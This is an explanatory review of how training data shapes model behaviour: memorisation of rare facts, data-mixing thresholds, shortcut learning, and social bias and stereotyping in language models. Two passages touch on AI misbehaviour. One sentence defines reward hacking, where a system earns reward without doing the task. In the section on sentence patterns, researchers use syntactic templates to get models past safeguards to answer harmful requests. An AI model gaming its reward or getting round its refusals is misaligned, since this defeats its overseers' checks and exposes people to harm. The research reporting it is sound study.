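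In Feldman's calculation, 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulations. A learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten classes.

The argument also applies to wrongly labelled examples. If a picture is the only one of its kind, its label is still the best available guess, so a learner that does well on the long tail will memorise some errors too. Methods that limit memorisation avoid this but reduce accuracy. Feldman cites an experiment with differential privacy, a training method that restricts how much any single example can influence the model. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on the more varied SVHN images of house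 numbers. He expects accuracy to fall disproportionately for rarer groups.

The more often a general rule covers rare cases, the less a real system has to memorise. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

### What models recall of rare facts

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues tested language models with quiz questions such as the birthplace of the poet Dante. They counted a training document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On a second set of questions, people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions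 weren't simply harder. The team also removed the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents.

That count was crude, since only about a third of the "relevant" documents sampled contained enough information to answer the question. The models are also long out of date. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer differently worded questions in both directions about it without the passage.

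The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. The table shows how Gemini 3 Pro did on facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the pages. Recall is measured among stored facts only.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
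| Recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

These results count against the view that models never learn rare facts, at least for facts of this kind. But developers favour Wikipedia as a training source, and other sites copy even its little-read articles. Calderon and colleagues themselves describe Wikipedia's facts as relatively prominent. Their test doesn't show whether models learn a fact that has only ten copies on the web.

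### Thresholds in data mixing

Developers often mix a small, fact-rich source into a much larger amount of web text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model may learn almost nothing from such a source until its share of the mixture passes a threshold. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. Its accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero when they made up 25% of the mixture or less, and rose steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after the team extended training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

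Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for limited capacity. Storing a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. Using the same capacity for general patterns in web text lowers it by an amount that shrinks as the model grows. A model that minimises its loss spends capacity wherever the return is higher, so facts below a certain frequency get none. If the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* in proportion to *M*^(−α), the return on an extra unit of capacity is proportional to *M*^(−α−1), and so is the threshold frequency:

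*f* ∝ 1/*M*^(α+1)

The measured exponent was 1.15, while the theory predicted 1.28. With the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer.

Longer training recovered most of the lost capacity in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk biographies, but almost none here. The competing text probably explains the difference. A model gains little from learning about people who each appear less than once on average in its training, but it can keep improving by learning the patterns in ordinary web text.

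The threshold also means that a model can learn more facts when some are removed from its training data. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies at random, so that the rest came up twice as often, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to 37%. In another experiment, adding compact restatements of facts from real Wikipedia biographies increased the number of facts learned twentyfold.

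These percentages don't apply directly to large models. The team tested models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on uniform biographies. It expects the jumps to be less visible with real sources, because their facts vary in difficulty and so have different thresholds. Large models clearly learn from Wikipedia even though its share of pretraining data is far below these thresholds, helped by their size and by other sites that repeat the same facts.

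### Languages with little text

A language can be rare in the data as a whole, and document counts may overstate how much usable text it has. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, applied filters designed for web text to every non-English edition of Wikipedia. Removing text in the wrong script, exact duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated 29% of the documents. In the Yorùbá edition, removing exact duplicates alone eliminated almost 60% of the 33,819 documents, and many of those removed contained only the word for "reference". Small editions were not always of poor quality, since 113 of the editions in the least-resourced languages fell into the best of four quality tiers.

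Even within a single language, models do worse on rare subjects than on common ones. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested a model trained specifically on culturally varied data. The task was to identify which person, place or thing a text refers to, in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese. The model's overall accuracy ranged from 76.2% in Tamil to 85.8% in Japanese. On the 5% of subjects with articles in the fewest language editions of Wikipedia, it scored between 44.2% and 50.0%. Depending on the language, this was 28 to 42 points below its overall accuracy, a much larger difference than the gap of about 10 points between Tamil and Japanese. None of the five languages is among the world's least written, so the test probably understates the differences between languages.

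### Search, larger models and transfer between languages

A system that can look up rare facts has less need to remember them. Kandpal and colleagues found that search made accuracy depend much less on the number of relevant training documents, though a mild dependence remained. But search only helps if someone has published the fact, the search engine finds the page, and the system searches instead of guessing. For a language with few documents, there may be no page to find. Search is also less useful in rare situations, because a system must recognise the half-hidden bus before it can look anything up.

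Larger models can learn rarer facts, as the threshold formula predicts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated from 2022 models that good accuracy on rare questions might take a quadrillion parameters, but the newer results on Wikipedia facts make that look far too pessimistic. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored the references' accuracy from 0 to 1. Within the Llama family, the score rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Across model families, it rose by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in published works on the topic. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a tenfold increase in parameters makes up for having several hundred times fewer published works on a topic, at least in the middle of the range. The test was generous because the models chose which works to cite and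 could pick the best known.

Making a model larger does not restore a fact that filtering has removed from its training data. Arbitrary facts also take up space in the model, and better reasoning does not reduce the space they need. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of an organisation's founding year. Even if a model can narrow it down to about 500 plausible years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits.

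It would also help if a model could read a fact in English and then use it in Arabic. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inserting invented facts into the training data in one or both languages. For English and Arabic, reading a fact in the other language was worth 0.9% as much to a 360-million-parameter model as reading it in the language of the question. For English and Russian, it was worth 1.9% as much. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 5.9%.

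Facts can fail to transfer between languages even when the grammar is identical. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that differed only in that each had its own token numbers. No facts transferred between the copies, even at 7 billion parameters. The separation that lets one model learn two languages without confusing them thus also prevents facts from transferring between them. Languages that share many tokens may do better, and the experiments did not cover post-training or the largest models. Translating Arabic word by word into English tokens before training raised the value of reading a fact in the other language to at most 12.6% of reading it in the same language, so a model still needed about eight such readings to match one in the same language.

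## How a model comes to rely on the wrong cue

Noise and rarity leave a model with too little good evidence, but a model can also go wrong on correct and plentiful data if it learns a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The counterpart in systems that learn from rewards is reward hacking, in which the system earns the reward without doing the task. A model may rely on a shortcut because it is the best predictor in the data, or because training favours simple or strong cues. These two causes often occur together, but more data or longer training can help only with the second.

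### When the shortcut is the best policy

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a lung disease from X-rays, and half of the patients in the training data have the disease. The true cue is a shadow on the lung, which gives the right answer for 80% of patients. The misleading cue is a mark that portable scanners leave on the image. Staff use these scanners mostly for people too ill to leave their beds, so the mark gives the right answer for 95% of patients. Assume that errors in the two cues are independent among patients with the disease, and also among those without it.

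Which cue the model follows matters only when the two disagree. The mark is right and the shadow wrong in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of all cases, and the shadow is right and the mark wrong in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. The mark is therefore right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. The best predictor follows the mark every time, scores 95%, and uses the shadow only to adjust its confidence.

Now the hospital starts using the portable scanner for everyone. Every image carries the mark, so the model diagnoses the disease in every patient and is right 50% of the time. A model that used only the shadow would still score 80%. But on the original data it would have scored 15 points lower than the model that relied on the mark, so a developer who compared the two on test data from the same source would have picked the wrong one.

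The model's confidence also drops too little to reveal the problem. If the model has learned the correct probabilities, it is 98.7% confident when the cues agree and 82.6% confident when they disagree. On the original data, its average confidence is 95%, which matches its accuracy. After the change, the cues agree half the time, and its average confidence is still about 91%, although its accuracy is 50%.

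Adding more true cues would help, but adding more X-rays from the same wards would not, because the link between scanner and illness is systematic in the data. The log-odds of independent cues add up, and they are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the mark and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the shadow. Two true cues as good as the shadow total 2.77, not quite enough to outweigh the mark. Three total 4.16, so the best predictor goes against the mark when all three contradict it.

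### Strong cues grow first

In the X-ray example, any method that finds the best predictor will learn the shortcut. Gradient training, which adjusts the model step by step to lower the loss, can learn a shortcut even when the true cue predicts better. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use a simple linear model in which the competition between two cues is easy to follow.

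Let the answer *y* be +1 or −1. The true cue always equals *y*. The misleading cue *a* equals *y* in a share α of the examples and −*y* in the rest. Each cue has a strength, β_c for the true cue and β_s for the misleading one, much as a bright patch in an image produces larger numbers than a faint one. The model multiplies each cue by an adjustable weight and adds the results:

score = *w*_c β_c *y* + *w*_s β_s *a*

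A positive score means that the model answers +1. The loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−*y* × score)), which is small when the score has the right sign and is large. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives each answer a probability of one half. Each example then pushes each weight by half of *y* times that weight's input. For the true cue this is always β_c/2. For the misleading cue it is +β_s/2 in a share α of the examples and −β_s/2 in the rest. On average, therefore,

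initial growth of *w*_c = β_c/2

initial growth of *w*_s = β_s(2α − 1)/2

The misleading cue's weight grows faster than the other cue's whenever β_s(2α − 1) exceeds β_c. For example, if α = 0.95, β_c = 1 and β_s = 2, the misleading cue's weight grows at a rate of 0.9 and the other cue's at 0.5. On the 5% of examples where the cue misleads, the score then moves towards the wrong answer, at a rate of 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.9 = −1.3. The model therefore gets worse on these exceptions at first, while it improves on everything else. Fazla and Hashemi prove a similar result for an idealised, extremely wide network. If the misleading cue is strong enough, the loss on the exceptions stays above 0.69, the loss of a 50/50 guess, for some time after training starts.

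Later in training, the exceptions gain influence. The push from an example is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer, so the common examples push less as the model gets them right. The misleading cue's contribution to the score, *w*_s β_s, eventually settles at ½ ln(α/(1 − α)), or 1.47 for α = 0.95, where the pushes from the two kinds of example balance, while the true cue's contribution keeps growing without limit. A model trained for long enough therefore gets the exceptions right as well.

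This recovery depends on the true cue never being wrong. In the X-ray example, the true cue is right 80% of the time and the scanner mark 95%, so training converges to a predictor that follows the mark. Longer training can thus overcome a shortcut's head start, but it can't remove a shortcut that predicts better than the true cue. A large network can also get the exceptions right by memorising them one by one, as networks did with random labels, and then nothing pushes it to learn the true cue.

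The same pattern appears in image networks. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset of land birds and water birds, most of them shown on a matching background. When Fazla and Hashemi trained a standard network on it, the background's contribution to the output levelled off much sooner than the bird's. Trained without any remedy for shortcuts, such a network averaged 98.0% accuracy but scored only 81.2% on the worst combination of bird and background.

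### Simple cues that crowd out better ones

A model can also come to rely on a cue because it is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a model needs to form the boundary between two classes using only that cue. A cue that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece, while a cue whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

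They then built images with a handwritten digit above a colour photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. To find out which part a trained network used, they replaced one part at a time with the corresponding part of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digit reduced the network's performance to chance, while replacing the photograph barely changed it. The networks used only the digit, although the photograph also predicted the class.

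A network that uses one perfect cue and ignores the other makes no errors on its training data, so Shah and colleagues also tested artificial data in which the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex cues allowed 100%. The networks still relied exclusively on the simple cue. This result separates the two causes of shortcuts, because the best predictor for these data uses the complex cues and training failed to find it.

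*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the experiment with joined images, using the photographs' labels as the right answers. On the test images, the network's answers matched the digits' labels about 99% of the time. The contrast in both experiments is extreme, since few real cues are as easy to tell apart as handwritten digits. Shah and colleagues present the wider relevance of their findings as a conjecture.

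LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* how a simple cue can hinder the learning of a complex one. Their inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The right answer depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule known as XOR, so neither entry is useful alone. The third entry is the shortcut because it usually equals the answer. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic form of gradient training.

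The shortcut's weights align with the answer almost immediately and then grow exponentially. Soon the network answers most examples correctly and confidently, so these examples barely change its weights, and it doesn't learn the XOR rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens with roughly as many examples as a network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

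The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the lists grow. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the XOR rule but also keeps the shortcut in a separate group of its internal units.

### What more data and other training methods change

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where its predictions are off:

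total cost = bits to describe the model + *N* × extra bits per example

A simple shortcut takes fewer bits to describe, but recording the right answers with it takes more bits per example. Suppose a photograph's background identifies the kind of bird 95% of the time and the bird's shape identifies it 99% of the time. Recording the right answers then takes 0.286 bits per example with the background and 0.081 bits with the shape. If the shape model takes 9,000 more bits to describe, the two totals are equal at 9,000/(0.286 − 0.081), or about 44,000 examples. With fewer examples, the shortcut gives the shorter total description.

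More data can therefore move a learner from a shortcut to the true cue, but only if the true cue predicts better. In the X-ray example it predicts worse, so no amount of data would cause the switch. More data can also do harm. Marty and colleagues consider training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, each with its own links between cues and answers. With enough data, a learner can predict better on the training data by recognising each environment and using its links, but these may fail in a new environment.

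Marty and colleagues tested this account on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's colour was a simple shortcut. Small watermarks, with a different set for each environment, were a complex shortcut that a network could use only after memorising many patterns. They report that the networks moved between cues in the order the theory predicts. However, the theory describes an ideal compressor, which real training only resembles.

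The training method also affects which cue a model relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer method used to train DeepSeek-V4 and other models. A model trained with SGD tends to learn the strongest cue first and the weaker ones later. Muon rescales each update so that all directions in a weight matrix change at the same rate, so the model learns strong and weak cues together.

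Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of digits that each contained one bright pixel, whose position indicated the digit. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel's position indicated a different digit. The network trained with SGD answered more often according to the digit, and the one trained with Muon according to the pixel. A single pixel is a very simple cue but a weak one compared with a whole digit, so SGD's bias toward strong cues made its network rely less on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the network trained with Muon did better than the one trained with SGD, as one would expect from the linear model when β_s rises.

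Learning simple solutions first can help in other ways. In another experiment, a small network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations during training. With SGD, it learned the rule they shared and also got the other 35 right, whereas with a simplified form of Muon it memorised the 14 and did poorly on the rest. These are toy problems, but they are evidence against treating simplicity bias as a defect to remove wherever possible.

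### Equal scores, different models

Test scores often can't show which cue a model has learned. With Shah and colleagues' images, for example, one network could use only the digit and another only the photograph. If both cues were perfect, both networks would score 100% on a test from the same source as the training data, but they would give opposite answers to an image of a zero above a truck. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. The training data and the test don't determine which of several models training will produce, and those models behave differently on other data.

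A larger test from the same source helps little. If two cues disagree on one example in 1,000, a test of 10,000 examples contains about ten on which the two networks differ. Their scores can then differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points, less than many developers would care about. Underspecification can also occur when both networks perform well. A developer might be content with either until the cues disagree more often, and the choice between them may have depended on something as incidental as the optimiser or the random numbers at the start of training.

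### Camera traces in image models

All the cues so far were visible or planted by the experimenters. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that people can't normally see, such as those left by JPEG compression and camera settings. They looked at vision encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. Such traces can become shortcuts because people photograph different things in different ways. For example, in a large web collection of captioned images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

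Stojnić and colleagues measured the link between JPEG settings and image classes on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to the traces these settings leave in images. This comparison alone is weak evidence that the stronger link caused the greater sensitivity, because the two datasets also differ in size and in their classes.

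The researchers therefore created the link between compression and class themselves. They assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings to each class in ImageNet-1k, then compressed a chosen share of each class's images with that combination and the rest with random settings. As this share rose, the trained networks' features contained more information about an image's compression, and also about its resizing and the make of the camera, which the researchers hadn't manipulated. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed in the same class-specific way, as expected if the networks were using compression as a shortcut.

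For camera settings, the team selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, with links of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 between the settings and the subject. To test whether the traces interfered with recognition, they had each encoder match photographs of the same thing taken with different types of camera. They compared how well it did when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query and when they came from another type. The difference was consistently larger for encoders trained on the set with the strongest link, and tended to be smaller for those trained on the set with the weakest. Nobody would have noticed this cue by looking through the training images, however carefully.

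### Sentence patterns in place of subject matter

A language model can learn to use a sentence's grammatical pattern as a shortcut for its topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 models further on 21,606 examples about relations between things, such as a city and its country or a book and its author. Each kind of relation had its own sequence of parts of speech, and the wording was deliberately neutral, for instance that a city "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The table gives the models' accuracy in supplying the second item in each pair, by number of parameters.

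| Test sentence | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same pattern, with antonyms | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Same pattern, with random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern of another kind of relation | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Replacing words with their antonyms hardly affected the answers, but using another relation's pattern cut accuracy by 41 to 54 points. Some of that drop may come from unfamiliar wording rather than from a link between pattern and subject. In the smallest model, a paraphrase lowered accuracy almost as much. The largest model's accuracy was 84% with paraphrases but 40% with another relation's pattern, which is much better evidence of a shortcut.

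Shaib and colleagues introduce the problem with a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" Such answers were unusual in their tests. Random words reduced accuracy to 24% or less, so the models usually needed more than the sentence pattern to answer correctly.

Shaib and colleagues planted the link between pattern and subject in this experiment, so the result can't show how common such links are in real training data. They therefore also tested finished models on tasks from a public collection of instructions. When OLMo 2 7B had to judge the sentiment of short messages, its accuracy was 85% with prompts in the task's usual pattern and 48% with another pattern. The accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model from Meta, dropped only from 84% to 81% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The effect varies a lot with the model and the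 task. The researchers also used sentence patterns to get around safeguards, getting OLMo 2 7B and a GPT-4o model to answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

### Confident false statements

Language models often answer questions about facts they have not learned. They can do this by using a shortcut, such as guessing that someone was born in Russia because their surname ends in "-kov". Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied surnames that hint at personal details in this way in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. The shortcut is also a stereotype when the cue marks a social group.

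In one experiment, researchers invented 20,000 people with six attributes each and trained small models on biographies of half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers then asked the models about people who were not in the training data and tested several ways of detecting false answers, including measures of the models' uncertainty and a classifier applied to their internal activity. Some of these methods worked well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9.

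The X-ray arithmetic helps explain the failure. If a surname points to the right answer 90% of the time, a model that has learned this will be about 90% confident in its guess about any stranger, whether or not the guess is true. That confidence is correct on average, but it doesn't help identify the false guesses. A clue such as a name lets a model guess better than Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows, but in Wang and colleagues' results the remaining errors are harder to catch.

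Training the models to answer "I don't know" about people they had not learned about also worked less well as ρ rose. The models refused less often, and their recall of people they had learned about got worse. Among models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, larger ones did no better. These models are all small by current standards, so it is unclear whether models hundreds of times larger would do better.

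Wang and colleagues tested such models on factual questions and grouped the answers by how often the things named in the question and answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. As this overlap increased, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. This would be justified if those answers were also right more often. But the detectors, which the team tested in full on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, had to separate right answers from wrong ones within each group. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance. Overlap in Wikipedia is only a rough measure of a shortcut, because two names can appear together for good reasons. The evidence that shortcuts make detectors fail is therefore stronger for the invented people than for real questions.

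## How skewed data becomes skewed behaviour

A model learns about social groups from text and images that some people chose to publish and that developers were able to collect. Both steps can skew what the model learns, even if every page is accurate. The way a system turns probabilities into answers can then exaggerate the skew, and post-training can hide it.

### Who writes and what crawlers can collect

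People do not contribute equally to the public web. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) cite studies suggesting that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male. A skew among authors influences which subjects get attention and from whose point of view, but it need not produce an equal skew in content, since a man can write an accurate article about midwifery.

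Crawlers then collect only part of what people have written. Site owners can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers may ignore, or put pages behind a login. This skews the data if some kinds of site do it more than others. Suppose newspapers and forums each publish half of the text about an election, and crawlers cannot collect 60% of the newspaper text and 10% of the forum text. Newspapers then supply 0.2/(0.2 + 0.45), or about 31%, of the collected text. The effect also depends on how much text each site holds and whether copies exist elsewhere, so counting the sites that block crawlers does not measure it. Quality filters then add to the skew because they affect some kinds of text more than others.

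Published material can also misrepresent the world even if every record is correct, as the early Covid-19 hospital data did. Guilbeault and colleagues examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that the women in them were consistently younger than the men. The average gap was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb, where they knew the celebrities' real ages. Yet the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. The skew comes from who becomes famous and whose picture people publish.

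### From associations to answers

In pretraining, a model learns how often words for men and women occur near words for jobs, ages and personal qualities. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, looked for such patterns inside a small model trained only on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and Mary Shelley. They searched its internal activity for units that responded to 11 themes, and the units for gender and kinship stood out most. Because they wrote the test prompts to evoke these themes, the result shows that the model represents them, but not what it would say about women or men.

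Guilbeault and colleagues found a closer match between data and model. They measured how strongly GPT-2 Large linked each of 3,495 social categories, such as "cook" or "intern", with men and with old age. The two measures correlated at 0.87, and eight other language models showed similar patterns.

A system can also exaggerate what it has learned. Suppose that 70% of the texts about a certain job pair it with a man, and that a model has learned this frequency exactly. The system's answers then depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours probable answers. If the model gives "man" a probability *p* and "woman" 1 − *p*, then at temperature *T* the system says "man" with probability

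*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

At a temperature of 0.5, the probability that the system outputs "man" is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. A system that always gives the most likely answer outputs "man" every time. The last column of the table shows how often the system would be right about a randomly chosen worker if men also made up 70% of real workers.

| How the system chooses | Says "man" | Right about a random worker |
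|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 58% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100% | 70% |

With the setting that gets the most individual workers' genders right, the system never describes anyone in the job as a woman. A developer who tunes a system for accuracy on single questions may therefore make its answers as a whole more distorted, even though the model's probabilities are correct.

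In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. For each résumé, they supplied only an occupation and a male or female name. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

ChatGPT also scored the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years that is only 1.2 points, and young women scored higher than young men. The difference in experience that ChatGPT invented is clearer evidence of bias, because nothing in the prompt justified it.

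### What post-training hides

Psychologists distinguish the attitudes people report from the associations they reveal in indirect tests. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to language models. In one prompt, the model has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each word in a list that includes "home", "children" and "management" (reproduced in Jessica, 2024, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about an earlier version of the work). Models that passed tests of open bias still tended to link women with the home and men with the office, and these associations predicted their choices in related decision tasks.

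*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used the same kind of test on medical topics. On a scale where zero means no association, the models averaged 0.38. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45 and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. This difference doesn't establish that larger models are more prejudiced. The models had to write a name after every word, and a larger model may be better at predicting which name people would expect based on human stereotypes. The decision tasks are stronger evidence because they test whether the association affects a model's decisions.

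In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models' decisions without mentioning race. They showed 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, then compared the probability each model assigned to various descriptions of the writer. In one of two settings, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real".

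For speakers of African American English, the most probable adjectives in several models included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These adjectives were less favourable than those Americans chose for African Americans in surveys since 1933. When asked directly about African Americans, most of the models gave adjectives more favourable than in any of those surveys. The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of others. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of others.

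Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, to see what post-training had changed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers know about open racism and train against it, but that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English equally.

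This is good evidence that dialect alone affected these models, because texts in other dialects or with random errors did not produce the same pattern. The evidence about post-training is weaker, since it comes from one pair of models that may have differed in other ways. All 12 models are long out of date.

### Guessing and stereotyping

A model can give a biased answer because it guesses when it should decline, or because its guesses lean towards a stereotype. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a widely used test, lets researchers tell these apart. A typical question describes an old man and a young man talking, then asks which of them has trouble remembering things. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". Let *S* be the share of answers that follow the stereotype and *A* the share that go against it. The usual bias score multiplies the share of answers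 that name someone by how far those answers lean:

score = (*S* + *A*) × (*S* − *A*)/(*S* + *A*) = *S* − *A*

A model that never declines, follows the stereotype in 65% of its answers and goes against it in the other 35% scores 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. A model that declines 70% of the time and follows the stereotype whenever it answers also scores 0.30. The first mainly needs to learn when to decline, while the second is much more biased when it does answer.

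Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, separate these behaviours. They treat a model as having one fixed preference among the three kinds of answer, called its prior, which each question reveals with some random variation. Because the ambiguous questions contain no evidence for either person, the inferred prior is close to an average of the model's answers, calculated using the logarithms of the ratios between their probabilities.

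Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had similar bias scores on questions about disability and religion. On disability, it seldom favoured "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both people. On religion, it mostly favoured "unknown", but the remaining probability leaned towards the stereotype. Cheng and colleagues tested only three models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. The prior also only summarises a model's answers and doesn't show what inside the model produces them.

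*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of question to compare direct and indirect references to a group. It replaces labels such as "old man" with "Person A" and adds a cue, such as Person A having wrinkles. It includes only the 60 cues on which human annotators substantially agreed. The table shows the results for ambiguous questions.

| Model | Correctly says "unknown": group named | With indirect cue | Bias score: group named | With indirect cue |
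|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models (average) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The open models' bias score was six times higher with indirect cues, apparently because the models guessed far more often, while the share of guesses that followed the stereotype hardly changed. With the group named, they gave an answer other than "unknown" 13% of the time, and a score of 0.05 implies that about 69% of those answers followed the stereotype. With indirect cues, they named someone 73% of the time, and about 71% of those answers followed it. These figures are rough because they come from averages. Post-training may have taught the models to decline when a question names a social group, without changing which person they choose when they guess. BBQ has also been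 public for years, so some models may have learned to answer its original wording.

The test format may encourage guessing. If a prompt mentions Person A's wrinkles and then asks about memory, a reader could assume that the wrinkles are relevant. Irrelevant facts, such as a blue pen, did not prompt such guesses, and the open models answered correctly at least 93% of the time in those cases. However, inferring a bad memory from wrinkles still requires a stereotype.

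Among the open models, the average bias score was highest for caste, at 0.60, and lowest for gender. Researchers have studied gender bias the most, which fits the view that developers correct the biases they test for. Adding five worked examples to the prompt reduced the overall average from 0.31 to 0.06, but the score for caste was still 0.23.

### Bias in written reasoning

Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another place to look for bias. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used another language model to label about 251,000 such texts from three open models answering BBQ questions. The labels recorded, for example, whether the reasoning made unsupported assumptions about a group, drew on outside knowledge about it, or kept returning to the same answers. They had checked the labelling model against human annotators.

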